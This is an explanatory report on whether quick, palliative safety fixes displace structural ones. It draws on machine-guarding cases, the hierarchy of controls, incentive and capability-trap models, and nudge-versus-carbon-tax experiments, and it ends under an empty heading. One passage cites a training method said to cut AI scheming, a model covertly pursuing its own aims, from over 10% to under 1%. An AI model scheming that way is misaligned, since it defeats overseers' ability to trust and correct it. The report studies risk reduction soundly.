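# Palliative and Structural Responses to Safety Failures, and Whether Quick Fixes Crowd Out Deeper Investment

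## What counts as a palliative response and what counts as a structural one

A *palliative response* to a safety failure reduces its harm or frequency without changing what produces it. A *structural response* changes the design, process, incentives or institution that produced the failure. An organisation or government can do both, but a common worry in industrial safety, public budgeting and artificial intelligence is that once a palliative response is in place, the structural work never gets done. This effect is called *crowding out*, a term from economics, where it describes government borrowing that displaces private investment.

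A *recurrence* is a later failure with the same underlying cause as an earlier one. For example, on June 5, 2025, an employee of All FAB Precision Sheetmetal in San Jose, California, lost a finger in a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. The machine was running without its required guard. According to Cal/OSHA (2026), the state's workplace safety regulator, another employee had lost a finger in a nearly identical accident twelve months earlier. The regulator issued citations of $43,500 after the 2024 injury, but the company did not correct the hazard. After the 2025 injury, the regulator issued penalties of $212,850, which the company has appealed.

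A company in that position has many options. It could put up a warning sign, retrain its operators, or discipline anyone who runs the machine unguarded. It could hand out push sticks that keep fingers away from the moving parts, bolt a fixed guard over those parts, or fit an interlock, which keeps the machine from starting until the guard closes. HSE's *Introduction to machinery safety*, the British regulator's advice to employers, includes several of these measures. The company could also buy a machine whose design leaves no gap for a finger, change production targets that reward running without a guard, or redesign the product so that nobody has to make that bend.

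The warning sign is palliative because it leaves the press brake as dangerous as it was, while the redesigned machine is structural. If the company puts up the sign and says that a guard will follow, the sign is an *interim measure*. The expected harm that will probably remain whatever the company does is the *residual risk*. The *marginal cost* is the cost of applying a fix to one more machine (or building, vehicle, copy or use), which is close to nothing for a sign and large for a new press brake.

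Quality managers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. In FDA's *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a training talk for makers of medical devices, the speaker finds a misspelled word on a slide. Fixing the word is a correction. Adding a spell-check to the office's process for preparing slides is a corrective action, because it removes the cause. If the office adds the spell-check after seeing another group's misspellings but before making any itself, that is a preventive action. A correction is narrower than a palliative response because it repairs a fault that has already appeared, whereas a palliative response such as a push stick may keep reducing injuries for years without removing their cause.

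### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety has a standard ranking of such measures. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, sets out five levels in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks in place of solvent-based ones.
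3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on access.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves, hard hats and respirators, protects the worker's body.

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures mostly by how much each depends on what people do. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls need little human action, while a respirator works only if the worker wears it correctly every time. Engineering controls can cost more up front, but NIOSH notes that they tend to cost less to run, and that protective equipment can become expensive when many workers use it daily.

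In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* make a ranking of this kind a legal duty. Employers must enclose dangerous parts with fixed guards as far as practicable. They may use other guards only where fixed ones are not practicable, and jigs and push-sticks only where other guards are not practicable either. They must also give workers the information, training and supervision they need, but these cannot replace a guard.

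Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They rank safety measures by where they act, starting with the training data, then the model, then the system around it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles inherently safe design because it acts early. But even a high-ranking measure is not guaranteed to work. The evidence they cite suggests that filtering may prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

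Hospitals have run into a related difficulty. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, which the hierarchy counts as weak, but these ranged from staff training to new divisions of responsibility and rearranged wards. They object that the hierarchy sorts measures by their visible type and ignores how well each one fits the hazard. The study did not measure whether the "weak" measures worked, so it cannot show that the ranking is wrong for hospitals. The objection still matters for the terms used here, because a reorganised ward can be a structural response even though the hierarchy puts it in the same category as a poster.

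### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris, who taught organisational behaviour at Harvard, and his collaborator Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of thinking that lead to the measures the hierarchy ranks. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) gives the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning the heat on or off whenever the temperature departs from 68 is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting. The pair's 1978 definition, quoted in the biographical article *Chris Argyris*, is that double-loop learning corrects an error in ways that modify "an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives".

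In the metal shop, a manager who finds the guard missing and puts it back is engaged in single-loop learning, since the policy already required a guard. A manager who asks why the shop's targets make operators want the guard off has begun double-loop learning. This distinction only partly overlaps with the one between palliative and structural responses. For example, buying a safer press brake under an unchanged safety policy is single-loop learning, but it is a structural response to the danger of the old machine.

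Argyris asserts that the vast majority of learning in organisations is single-loop, and describes a newspaper whose new financial system hid the rivalry among managers that it was supposed to reduce. Such cases are suggestive, but *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and close associates did most of the research behind these ideas. The distinction is more useful for describing responses than for showing how often each kind occurs.

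### The label depends on the cause

Most accidents have several causes, and a measure can remove one without addressing another. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* counts machine safeguards among "structural modifications", which is clearly right for the danger of an exposed moving part. But if the part is exposed because workers keep taking the guard off, a new guard doesn't address their reasons for removing it.

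DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated, temporarily or permanently, on 27.2% of machines. They most often said this happened during troubleshooting and fault clearance (63.3%), when someone has to see the machine move and the guard is in the way. The estimated share of machines was 33% where managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they did not. These are estimates from volunteers, and firms with tolerant managers may differ in other ways too. Still, the pattern points to machines that lack a safe mode for clearing jams and managers who tolerate defeated safeguards, and guards address neither cause.

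*OSHA Cites Piggly Wiggly Franchisee For Serious Violations After Amputation* (Mehta, 2026) describes a case of this sort. In January 2026 a supermarket worker lost four fingers while cleaning a commercial grinder, when a colleague stepped on the foot pedal. Federal inspectors cited the employer for bypassing the grinder's guards and for having no programme for controlling hazardous energy, which would include procedures to keep a machine from starting while someone works on it.

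The table applies the two labels to the metal shop, once for each cause.

| Response | Level in the hierarchy | Cause: the moving part is exposed | Cause: guards get in the way of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Administrative | Palliative | Palliative |
| Fixed guard | Engineering | Structural | Palliative |
| Safe slow mode for clearing jams | Engineering | Palliative | Structural |
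| Targets that allow time for guarded work | Administrative | Palliative | Structural |
| Product redesigned to need no bend | Elimination | Structural | Structural |

Whether training is palliative or structural also depends on the cause of the problem. If people get hurt because they do not know a procedure, teaching it to them removes the cause, and Liberati and colleagues note that training may then do more good than new equipment. The speaker in the FDA talk, a former auditor, became suspicious when a firm repeatedly gave training as its corrective action. If a problem persists after repeated training, lack of knowledge probably did not cause it.

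A response can be structural and still fail. The state's $43,500 in citations after the 2024 injury were a structural response because they acted on the company's financial incentive to run equipment without guards, but they did not prevent the next amputation.

### Speed, visibility and depth

The phrase "quick fix" conflates properties that don't always occur together. Speed is how soon a measure takes effect after the decision to adopt it. Visibility is how easily the people who judge the decision-maker can see that the measure was taken. Depth is how far back in the chain of causes the measure acts, and it alone determines whether a response is structural.

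A structural response can be very fast. An article in the trade magazine Safety+Health describes a worker who gets hurt while taking a sample. The investigation covers training, protective equipment and the sampling station, and the article raises the question of whether anyone asked if the worker needed to take the sample. If nobody needs the result, a manager can remove the hazard that afternoon by dropping the task. According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution are often the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed.

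Palliative responses can be slow. A proper respirator programme involves assessing the hazards, choosing the equipment, training everyone who wears it, replacing worn parts and monitoring whether the programme still works. This can take months in a large plant, and it doesn't remove the solvent from the air.

A measure's visibility also varies separately from its depth and speed. A warning sign and a new machine are both visible, but only the machine is a deep change. Dropping an unnecessary task is also deep, but a visitor to the plant would never notice it. Any theory in which a quick fix displaces deeper work by satisfying onlookers is therefore about visible measures, whether or not they are fast.

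### What the crowding-out claim asserts

A quick fix crowds out structural work if it causes an organisation to do less of that work than it would have done without the fix. If the organisation does more, the fix has caused *crowding in*, perhaps by giving it time or building support for the deeper work. If the amount is the same either way, the fix had no effect on structural work, even if the organisation did very little of it.

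Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the quick fix, so researchers need indirect evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The best source is an experiment that assigns the quick fix at random. Failing that, researchers can compare similar places where only some received it, or look for records of people who shelved a structural plan already under way because the quick fix had arrived.

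People often confuse this claim with two weaker ones. The first is that quick fixes are common, which can be shown by counting responses of each type. Liberati and colleagues cite a review of hospital accident investigations in which 78% of the resulting measures were administrative and 3.3% eliminated the hazard. These figures give no information about S₀, because the hospitals that chose training might otherwise have rebuilt their procedures or done nothing.

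Showing that structural work is underfunded requires a different kind of evidence, namely an estimate of how much harm another dollar spent on it would prevent, compared with what that dollar could do elsewhere. Structural work can be underfunded even when there is no quick fix. A firm may neglect machine safety simply because injured workers and their insurers bear most of the cost of injuries. Cal/OSHA says All FAB failed to correct a known hazard, but nothing in its account suggests that a lesser measure took the place of a guard. Recurrence is therefore not evidence of crowding out either.

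In AI safety, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues both that a focus on human extinction becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research and that visible short-term safety benefits can help sustain long-term investment. The article draws on a review of 383 papers, which found a diverse field with only a very small fraction of papers explicitly about extinction. Both effects are plausible, but a count of papers can't establish either one without some idea of what researchers would have published otherwise.

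A quick fix can be worthwhile even if it crowds out a structural one, depending on how long it delays the structural fix. Suppose a shop has ten injuries a year and a redesign would cut them to one a year. Without a quick fix, the redesign arrives after two years, and the shop has 28 injuries over ten years. Now suppose a quick fix immediately cuts injuries to six a year but delays the redesign. The ten-year total is 25 if the redesign arrives after three years and 35 if it arrives after five. The quick fix reduces total injuries only if the redesign arrives within a little over three and a half years.

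### Why palliative responses are often right

The strongest reason to start with a palliative response is that the cause is often unknown right after a failure. A structural response aimed at the wrong cause spends money without removing the hazard. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who run large computer services, advises them to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the root cause of a major outage. They can divert traffic or switch off parts of the system, but they should preserve the logs, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence that a structural response would need. Manufacturing standards allow the same order of work. ANSI's *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* explains that a correction may come before the corrective action and can stop the problem while the analysis continues.

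Some hazards cannot be eliminated even when they are well understood, and the task is then to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, gives the example of a nuclear plant, which inherently carries some risk of a radiological spill. Its AI example is a training method that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research presented as cutting the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The paper treats this as risk reduction, which leaves a residual risk for someone to accept or refuse.

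Structural work takes time. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control*, advice from the US federal workplace regulator, tells employers to eliminate or control serious hazards immediately and to use interim controls while they develop longer-term ones. It also tells them to assign each control to a named person, set a target completion date and track progress. An employer who follows this advice leaves a record of what was supposed to replace the interim measure, and when. An inspector can later compare that record with what is on the shop floor.

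## Theories of how a quick fix could displace or help deeper work

An employer who installs an interim control has less to gain from the permanent one, because less harm remains to prevent. This is the simplest way a quick fix can displace a structural one, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake.

### Residual risk

Let *L* be the loss that a hazard causes in an average year. A quick fix removes a share *q* of it, which leaves (1 − *q*)*L*. A structural fix removes a share *s* of what remains, and costs *K* a year. The structural fix pays for itself if

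*s*(1 − *q*)*L* > *K*

Suppose a hazard costs a company $10 million a year, and a redesign costing $5 million a year would remove 80% of whatever loss remains after any quick fix. Without a quick fix, the redesign saves $8 million a year, so the company should go ahead. With a quick fix that halves the loss, the redesign saves only $4 million a year, so the company should drop it. The redesign stops being worth its cost once the quick fix removes more than 37.5% of the loss.

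This is crowding out, but it is also the right decision. With the quick fix alone, the company loses $5 million a year plus the cost of the fix. With the redesign alone, its losses and costs would total $7 million a year, so the quick fix is better if it costs less than $2 million a year.

The company makes the wrong decision if it overestimates the quick fix. Suppose it believes *q* is 0.5 when it is actually 0.1. The redesign would then save $7.2 million a year, and dropping it costs the company a net $2.2 million a year. This mistake is easy to make when the quick fix is visible. A manager can see a new guard every day, but has to count injuries for months or years to learn how many it prevents.

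Crowding out can also do harm when the company judges *q* correctly but bears only part of the loss. If it bears 70%, the redesign saves it $5.6 million a year, just enough to justify the cost. A quick fix that removes 11% of the loss is then enough to make the redesign unprofitable for the company, even though the redesign would still prevent about $7.1 million a year in harm to everyone involved. If the company bears only half the loss, it would not pay for the redesign even without the quick fix, so the quick fix displaces nothing.

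### A fixed budget or staff

A structural fix can be well worth its cost and still not happen because the quick fix has used some of the money it needed. If the quick fix removes only 20% of the loss, the redesign still saves $6.4 million a year, which is more than it costs. But a safety department with $5 million to spend can't pay for the redesign after putting $1 million into the quick fix. Companies can often borrow money or move it between departments, but it is harder to find more engineers who understand the system, so the two fixes may compete more for staff than for money.

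Repenning (2001) modelled this conflict in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. His simulated company launches one product a year and spends up to two years on each, so it always has two under way. Early work, such as finding out what customers want, makes errors less likely when engineers design the product the following year. Late work is designing the product and repairing the errors. The same pool of engineers does all the work, and the product closest to launch has priority. In this report's terms, repairing errors is palliative and early work is structural.

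The chance that a design task goes wrong is *a* + *b*(1 − *f*), where *a* is the unavoidable error rate, *b* is the additional error rate that early work can prevent, and *f* is the share of early work that the engineers completed the year before.

Repenning then gave the company extra work for a single year. After a 20% increase, it fell behind on early work but later caught up. After a 25% increase, it never caught up, even though the workload had returned to normal. The engineers had skipped early work to deal with the rush, so the next product had more errors, and fixing them took time from early work on the product after that.

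Whether a rush does lasting damage depends on spare capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that each product needs 200 early tasks and 600 design tasks, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. If the engineers do all the early work, a fifth of their design attempts fail, so they need 750 attempts, or 950 tasks in total. If they do none of it, half their attempts fail and they need 1,200. A company that can handle more than 1,200 tasks a year will recover from any rush, while one that can handle fewer than 950 will slide into permanent repair work even without a rush. Only a company between those limits can permanently lose its early work because of a single rush.

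These simulation results depend heavily on the rule that the late project always comes first. Repenning bases that rule partly on interviews. One project manager told researchers that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

### Rewards for measurable work

Managers may neglect structural work even when they have time for it, if their pay or promotion depends on something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect others, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

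Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can tell whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless. A bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that work is divided between speed and care.

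A plant that rewards its safety manager for closing incident reports within 30 days gives the manager a reason to choose quick fixes. The manager can close a report by retraining an operator, but finding out why operators keep making the same error may take a year and produce no measurable result. Politicians may face a similar incentive if voters notice relief more than prevention, and a firm may prefer a visible measure because it could help the firm avoid regulation.

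The theory also allows for the opposite result. In the two-task version, the best reward for the measured task depends on

*B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the employee does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the employee does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, *C*₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less. If one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward it more. For example, an engineer who patches a fault in a program has to study the surrounding code, which may make it easier to redesign that code later.

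Employers can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A plant could pay one team bonuses for fast repairs and give another team fixed pay to look for causes.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), found that developers were more likely to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, safety in production or the needs of clients. This pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that work on those risks took effort away from others, because the developers might have ignored the other risks anyway.

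### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, try to explain why managers keep relying on short-term measures that leave them worse off. They built their theory from two improvement programmes at a carmaker, and then compared it with what they saw at other companies. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on *capability*, meaning how much an hour of work produces. Capability grows when people spend time on improvement. Without that time it wears away, as machines age and procedures go out of date. When output falls short of the target, four feedback loops come into play:

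1. Work harder. Managers press people to put in more hours. Output rises at once and the shortfall shrinks, but only while the extra hours last.
2. Work smarter. Managers press people to improve the process. This also shrinks the shortfall, but it takes a few months for simple machinery and can take several years for something like product development. Some attempts fail.
3. Reinvestment. When capability rises, the shortfall shrinks and people have more time for improvement, which raises capability further. When capability falls, people have to spend more time on production, so they do less improvement and capability falls again.
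4. Shortcuts. People who have no more hours to give skip maintenance, training or documentation. This frees time for production, so the shortfall shrinks immediately.

Repenning and Sterman ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, people shifted time from improvement to production. Output rose immediately because capability had not yet changed, but capability then eroded until output was lower than at the start. In the other, people shifted time from production to improvement. Output fell at first and then settled at a permanently higher level.

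Shortcuts look successful because capability takes time to decay. A supervisor who skips maintenance gets more running time this month, and the breakdowns come so much later that they seem to have another cause. Suppose managers pressure each worker to spend six more hours a week on production. Each worker finds two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The managers see six extra hours and conclude that the workers had been slacking. They overestimate the effect of pressure by a factor of three, so they use it again when output falls.

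The equivalent in safety is a maintenance crew that is too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was available 10–15% less. A team there turned a model of the trap into a game for plant staff and promoted planned maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so better management may explain some of this difference.

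BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, went through the same sequence as the second simulation. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of its programme, but the average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do this for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that nobody had time for improvement. A tight budget can't explain it, since the fix cost so little.

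The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* gives another reason to doubt that money is always the constraint. It describes two programmes in a manufacturer's electronics division. One had a staff of four and almost no budget, and cut the average time to make a product from more than 15 days to less than one. The other had ample resources and top management's support but, apart from introducing new design software, met only about 20% of its goals. The article attributes much of the difference to whether managers blamed the process or the people. It also notes that defective parts are easy to see on the factory floor, while the faults in the process that produces them are often invisible.

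### Shifting the burden

The capability trap comes from system dynamics, which also describes a more general pattern called *shifting the burden*. isee systems' *Shifting the Burden* (2010) traces this pattern to management writer Peter Senge's 1990 book *The Fifth Discipline*. According to The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited*, a quick solution relieves a problem's symptom and so draws attention away from its cause. The quick solution often also has a side effect that makes the deeper solution harder to carry out.

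The side effect distinguishes this pattern from the residual-risk model. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* illustrates it with a local branch of an insurance company that receives a claim too complex for its staff. Head office sends a team of experts, who handle it well. Ambitious adjusters at the branch see that the interesting work happens elsewhere and leave. The branch can't replace them with equally able people, so it calls in the experts more and more often. If the experts were then withdrawn, the branch would be worse off than if they had never come, because the people it could have trained are gone.

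This template for thinking about cases is easy to apply too freely. In the insurance example, complex claims are rare and a team of experts in every branch would cost too much, so sending experts from head office may simply be the cheapest way to handle them. Showing that the burden has shifted harmfully would require evidence that the branch lost skills because of the experts' visits, and that those skills were worth more than what the visits saved.

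### Risk compensation

People may use a safer system more dangerously, an effect called *risk compensation*. Hedlund's 2000 review describes it as the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. It differs from crowding out because it changes how people use a system, not how much structural work anyone does on it.

Risk compensation can nevertheless lead to crowding out. Suppose the quick fix in the first example halves the harm from each hour of use, and people respond by using the machine for 80% more hours. The annual loss then falls only from $10 million to $9 million. A company that expected *q* to be 0.5 really has a *q* of 0.1, and if it doesn't notice, it will wrongly drop the redesign. (The extra hours presumably have some value too, which makes up for part of the loss.)

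In theory, risk compensation can more than cancel the gain in safety. For example, if a mountain route is so dangerous that nobody climbs it, adding ropes could lead to its first deaths by making people willing to try. In practice, the effect seems to be smaller. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study that found no overall benefit from American car safety standards. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on risk compensation and HIV prevention, notes that later research showed his results were wrong.

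*Risk Compensation* gives more direct evidence from a controlled trial that encouraged cyclists to wear helmets. In 2,621 video recordings of 587 participants, men rode at 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at about the same speed either way. The investigators judged that the men's extra speed was unlikely to offset the helmets' protection. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, likewise concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

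Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, used data on 2.6 million cars in Israel to study systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, get too close to the car in front or approach a pedestrian. Car models with these systems collected more speeding tickets. Once the researchers took parking tickets into account, as a sign of how prone drivers were to break rules, the link held only for the models with rule-breaking drivers. The data cover models, not individual drivers, so people who like to speed may have bought better-equipped cars.

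Some writers make the stronger claim, called *risk homeostasis*, that people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. If so, most safety measures would be pointless. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes this claim from the weaker one and finds that people stand closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation is at best partial.

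How much people compensate for a safety measure also depends on four factors identified by Hedlund. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists them as the visibility of the measure, its perceived effect, people's motivation to change their behaviour and their control over the situation. A fix that users never notice should therefore cause little compensation. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) models people who misjudge risks and end up taking bigger ones than they intended, and shows that a regulator can sometimes help by making the environment seem less safe.

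### How a quick fix can help deeper work

A quick fix may make structural work more likely to succeed by letting that work wait until someone has found the cause. The value of being able to choose later, with better information, is called *option value*.

Suppose again that a hazard costs $10 million a year and has two equally likely causes. A redesign has a one-time cost of $6 million. It removes 80% of the loss if it addresses the right cause and none otherwise. An investigation will identify the cause after a year, and a company that has guessed wrong will then pay for a second redesign. Over ten years, a company that guesses immediately can expect to spend $9 million on redesigns and lose $24 million to the hazard, for a total of $33 million. If it waits for the investigation, the total is $34 million, so guessing is slightly better.

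A quick fix that costs $1 million and halves the loss during the first year lowers the total to $31 million if the company guesses and $30 million if it waits, so waiting becomes the better choice. But if the company learns the cause on time and then puts off the redesign for another year, still relying on the quick fix, the total rises to $34 million, which is more than guessing at the start would have cost without the quick fix.

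Waiting also has to produce knowledge, a condition that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out in a model of how companies develop the most advanced AI. A company that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months at each level, with a risk of catastrophe throughout. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the added knowledge lowers risk by more than the added time raises it. In the model, a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety research, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on whether the safety research continues.

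A quick fix can reveal something about the cause of the problem. If operators keep removing a new guard to clear jams, for example, their manager learns that the machine needs a safer way to clear them. Such information can make the structural fix cheaper or more effective. In the first example, after the quick fix halved the loss, the redesign would save $4 million a year but cost $5 million. If the company learns enough to do the redesign for $3 million a year, it becomes worth doing. But a quick fix that hides the symptoms leaves investigators with fewer incidents to learn from.

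Quick fixes can also free up staff. In Repenning's model, a company stuck in repair work stays there unless something intervenes. A quick fix that saved its engineers enough hours could move it back past the point where early work starts to recover, provided managers did not fill those hours with new projects.

An early success can win support for more ambitious work. At the Lima refinery, the programme began with an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer, none of them in top management. Their pilot projects went well, word spread, and 80% of employees eventually took part. Those pilots were small improvements to the process, so the case shows only that visible results can attract support. A palliative measure might instead persuade people that the problem is solved.

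### Telling the mechanisms apart

Most of the harmful mechanisms lead to the same outcome, less structural work after a quick fix. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Mechanism | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Lower residual risk, judged correctly | Structural work falls in line with the harm the quick fix really removes, and accurate figures do not revive it |
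| Overestimated quick fix | Structural work recovers once decision-makers see accurate figures, with no change in budget or rewards |
| Fixed budget or staff | Structural work recovers when the quick fix has its own money and people |
| Rewards for measurable work | Structural work recovers when the reward for the quick fix ends, with the same budget and staff |
| Capability trap | Results improve at first and then fall below their starting point, after a drop in time spent on improvement |
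| Shifting the burden | After the quick fix ends, the organisation is less able to do structural work than before, even with the same money and time |
| Risk compensation | Users take more risks when they notice the measure and do not when it is hidden, whatever happens to structural work |
| Option value | Structural work starts later but addresses the right cause more often, especially where the cause was uncertain and mistakes are expensive |
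| Information | Structural plans change in response to what the quick fix revealed |
| Freed staff | Time spent on structural work rises by some part of the hours that the quick fix saves |
| Support | People who saw the quick fix succeed become more willing to pay for structural work, even if they learned nothing new about the cause |

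## Experiments on whether a milder measure weakens support for a stronger one

It is hard to assign quick fixes to organisations at random when real budgets are involved, but much easier to test how a mild measure affects people's opinions. Researchers can offer the measure to some people and not others, and see whether the first group is less willing to support a stronger one.

Most of these experiments concern climate policy, where the mild measure is often a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose as before. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they ran their experiments in response to a decade-long debate about whether nudges displace costlier policies. In that debate, the economist Richard Thaler, a founder of the approach, pointed out that the only reference critics gave was a newspaper op-ed, which Loewenstein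 had co-written.

### A green default and a carbon tax

In the first of six experiments, 201 people in the United States read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a default that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The tax is structural because it changes the incentive to emit, while the default leaves that incentive unchanged and affects only household electricity. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and the other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither.

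In the first group, 70% adopted the tax. In the second, 55% adopted it, alone or with the default. Everyone had read about both policies, so the drop came from being able to adopt the default, not from hearing about it. The second group could also choose both policies, so no one had to give up the tax to get the default.

The table gives the main comparisons from all six experiments. In the first three, "without" means participants could not adopt the milder measure. In the last three, it means they decided on the stronger measure before considering the milder one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the milder measure had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

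| Experiment | Stronger measure | Milder measure | Support without | Support with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 people) | Carbon tax | Green default | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 2 (800 people) | Carbon tax | Green default | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| 2 | Carbon tax, described as painful | Green default | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 3 (802 people) | Carbon tax, described as painful | Green default | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
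| 3 | Carbon tax, described as painful | Pension default | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
| 4 (1,208 people) | Carbon tax | Green default | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
| 4 | Larger Social Security programme | Pension default | 59% | 41% | below 0.001 |
| 5 (641 policy-school alumni) | Carbon tax | Green default | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| 5 | Larger Social Security programme | Pension default | 64% | 54% | 0.068 |
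| 6 (757 people) | Carbon tax | Green default | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

Support for the stronger measure fell in all nine comparisons where the two measures addressed the same problem, by 8 to 19 percentage points, and five of these drops were significant. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. For example, the second experiment's result for the painful tax is weak evidence that crowding out disappears when a tax looks costly. Support fell about as much as it did under the milder description, and it fell 19 points under the same painful description in the third experiment.

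The third experiment tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. It offered some participants a policy that automatically enrolled employees in a pension plan. This had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so the presence of a second policy was not enough to reduce it. The fourth experiment also varied the order of the decisions. Considering the default first reduced support for the tax, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the default, which stayed at about 86%. If people had just become less enthusiastic by the second question, support for each policy should have fallen when it came second.

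### People who know about policy

For the fifth experiment, the researchers emailed 4,455 graduates of Carnegie Mellon University's school of public policy. Of these, 641 completed the survey, and 54% of those said their current or past work involved public policy. Each respondent judged a tax and a default in both climate policy and retirement saving. Those who saw the tax first in one area saw the default first in the other.

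The default reduced support for the carbon tax by 17 points, about as much as in the fourth experiment. The 10-point drop for Social Security was just short of statistical significance, but the effect was significant in both areas among graduates with policymaking experience. These graduates resemble real decision-makers more than an online panel does, though only 14% of the school's graduates responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

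Despite their expertise, the graduates also overestimated the milder measure, on average rating the defaults as more effective than the taxes. In the first experiment, the online participants had rated the green default and the carbon tax as about equally effective, and the tax as much more painful. Someone who believes this has little reason to adopt the tax, but the belief is wrong because the tax would cut emissions far more.

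### Telling people how little the default achieves

If people support the stronger measure less because they overestimate the quick fix, accurate information should restore their support. The sixth experiment tested this with three groups. In the group that judged the tax first, 70% supported it. In the group that judged the default first, 60% supported the tax. The third group also judged the default first, but was told that such defaults move only some households to green energy, that household electricity accounts for a small part of emissions, and that the policy would therefore have very little impact. In that group, 72% supported the tax.

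Support for the default was 79% among people who received the information and 82% among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hagmann and colleagues conclude that people can see value in a cheap measure even when it does little.

A fourth group instead read that governments could use carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes, as British Columbia had done, and support for the tax in this group was 73%. This result is harder to interpret because good news about a tax might raise support for it whether or not a default is on offer. Separating the two effects would have required another group that read the good news and judged the tax first. The message about the default has a milder version of this problem because it included the point that most emissions come from elsewhere, which is an argument for a broad policy such as a carbon tax.

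False beliefs probably don't explain the whole effect. Even participants who rated the tax as more effective were less likely to adopt it when the default was available. The researchers suggest that people want to avoid the cost of a tax and so welcome a reason to think something cheaper will be enough. A clear statement when people are deciding makes this harder to believe.

### Voluntary programmes that pre-empt regulation

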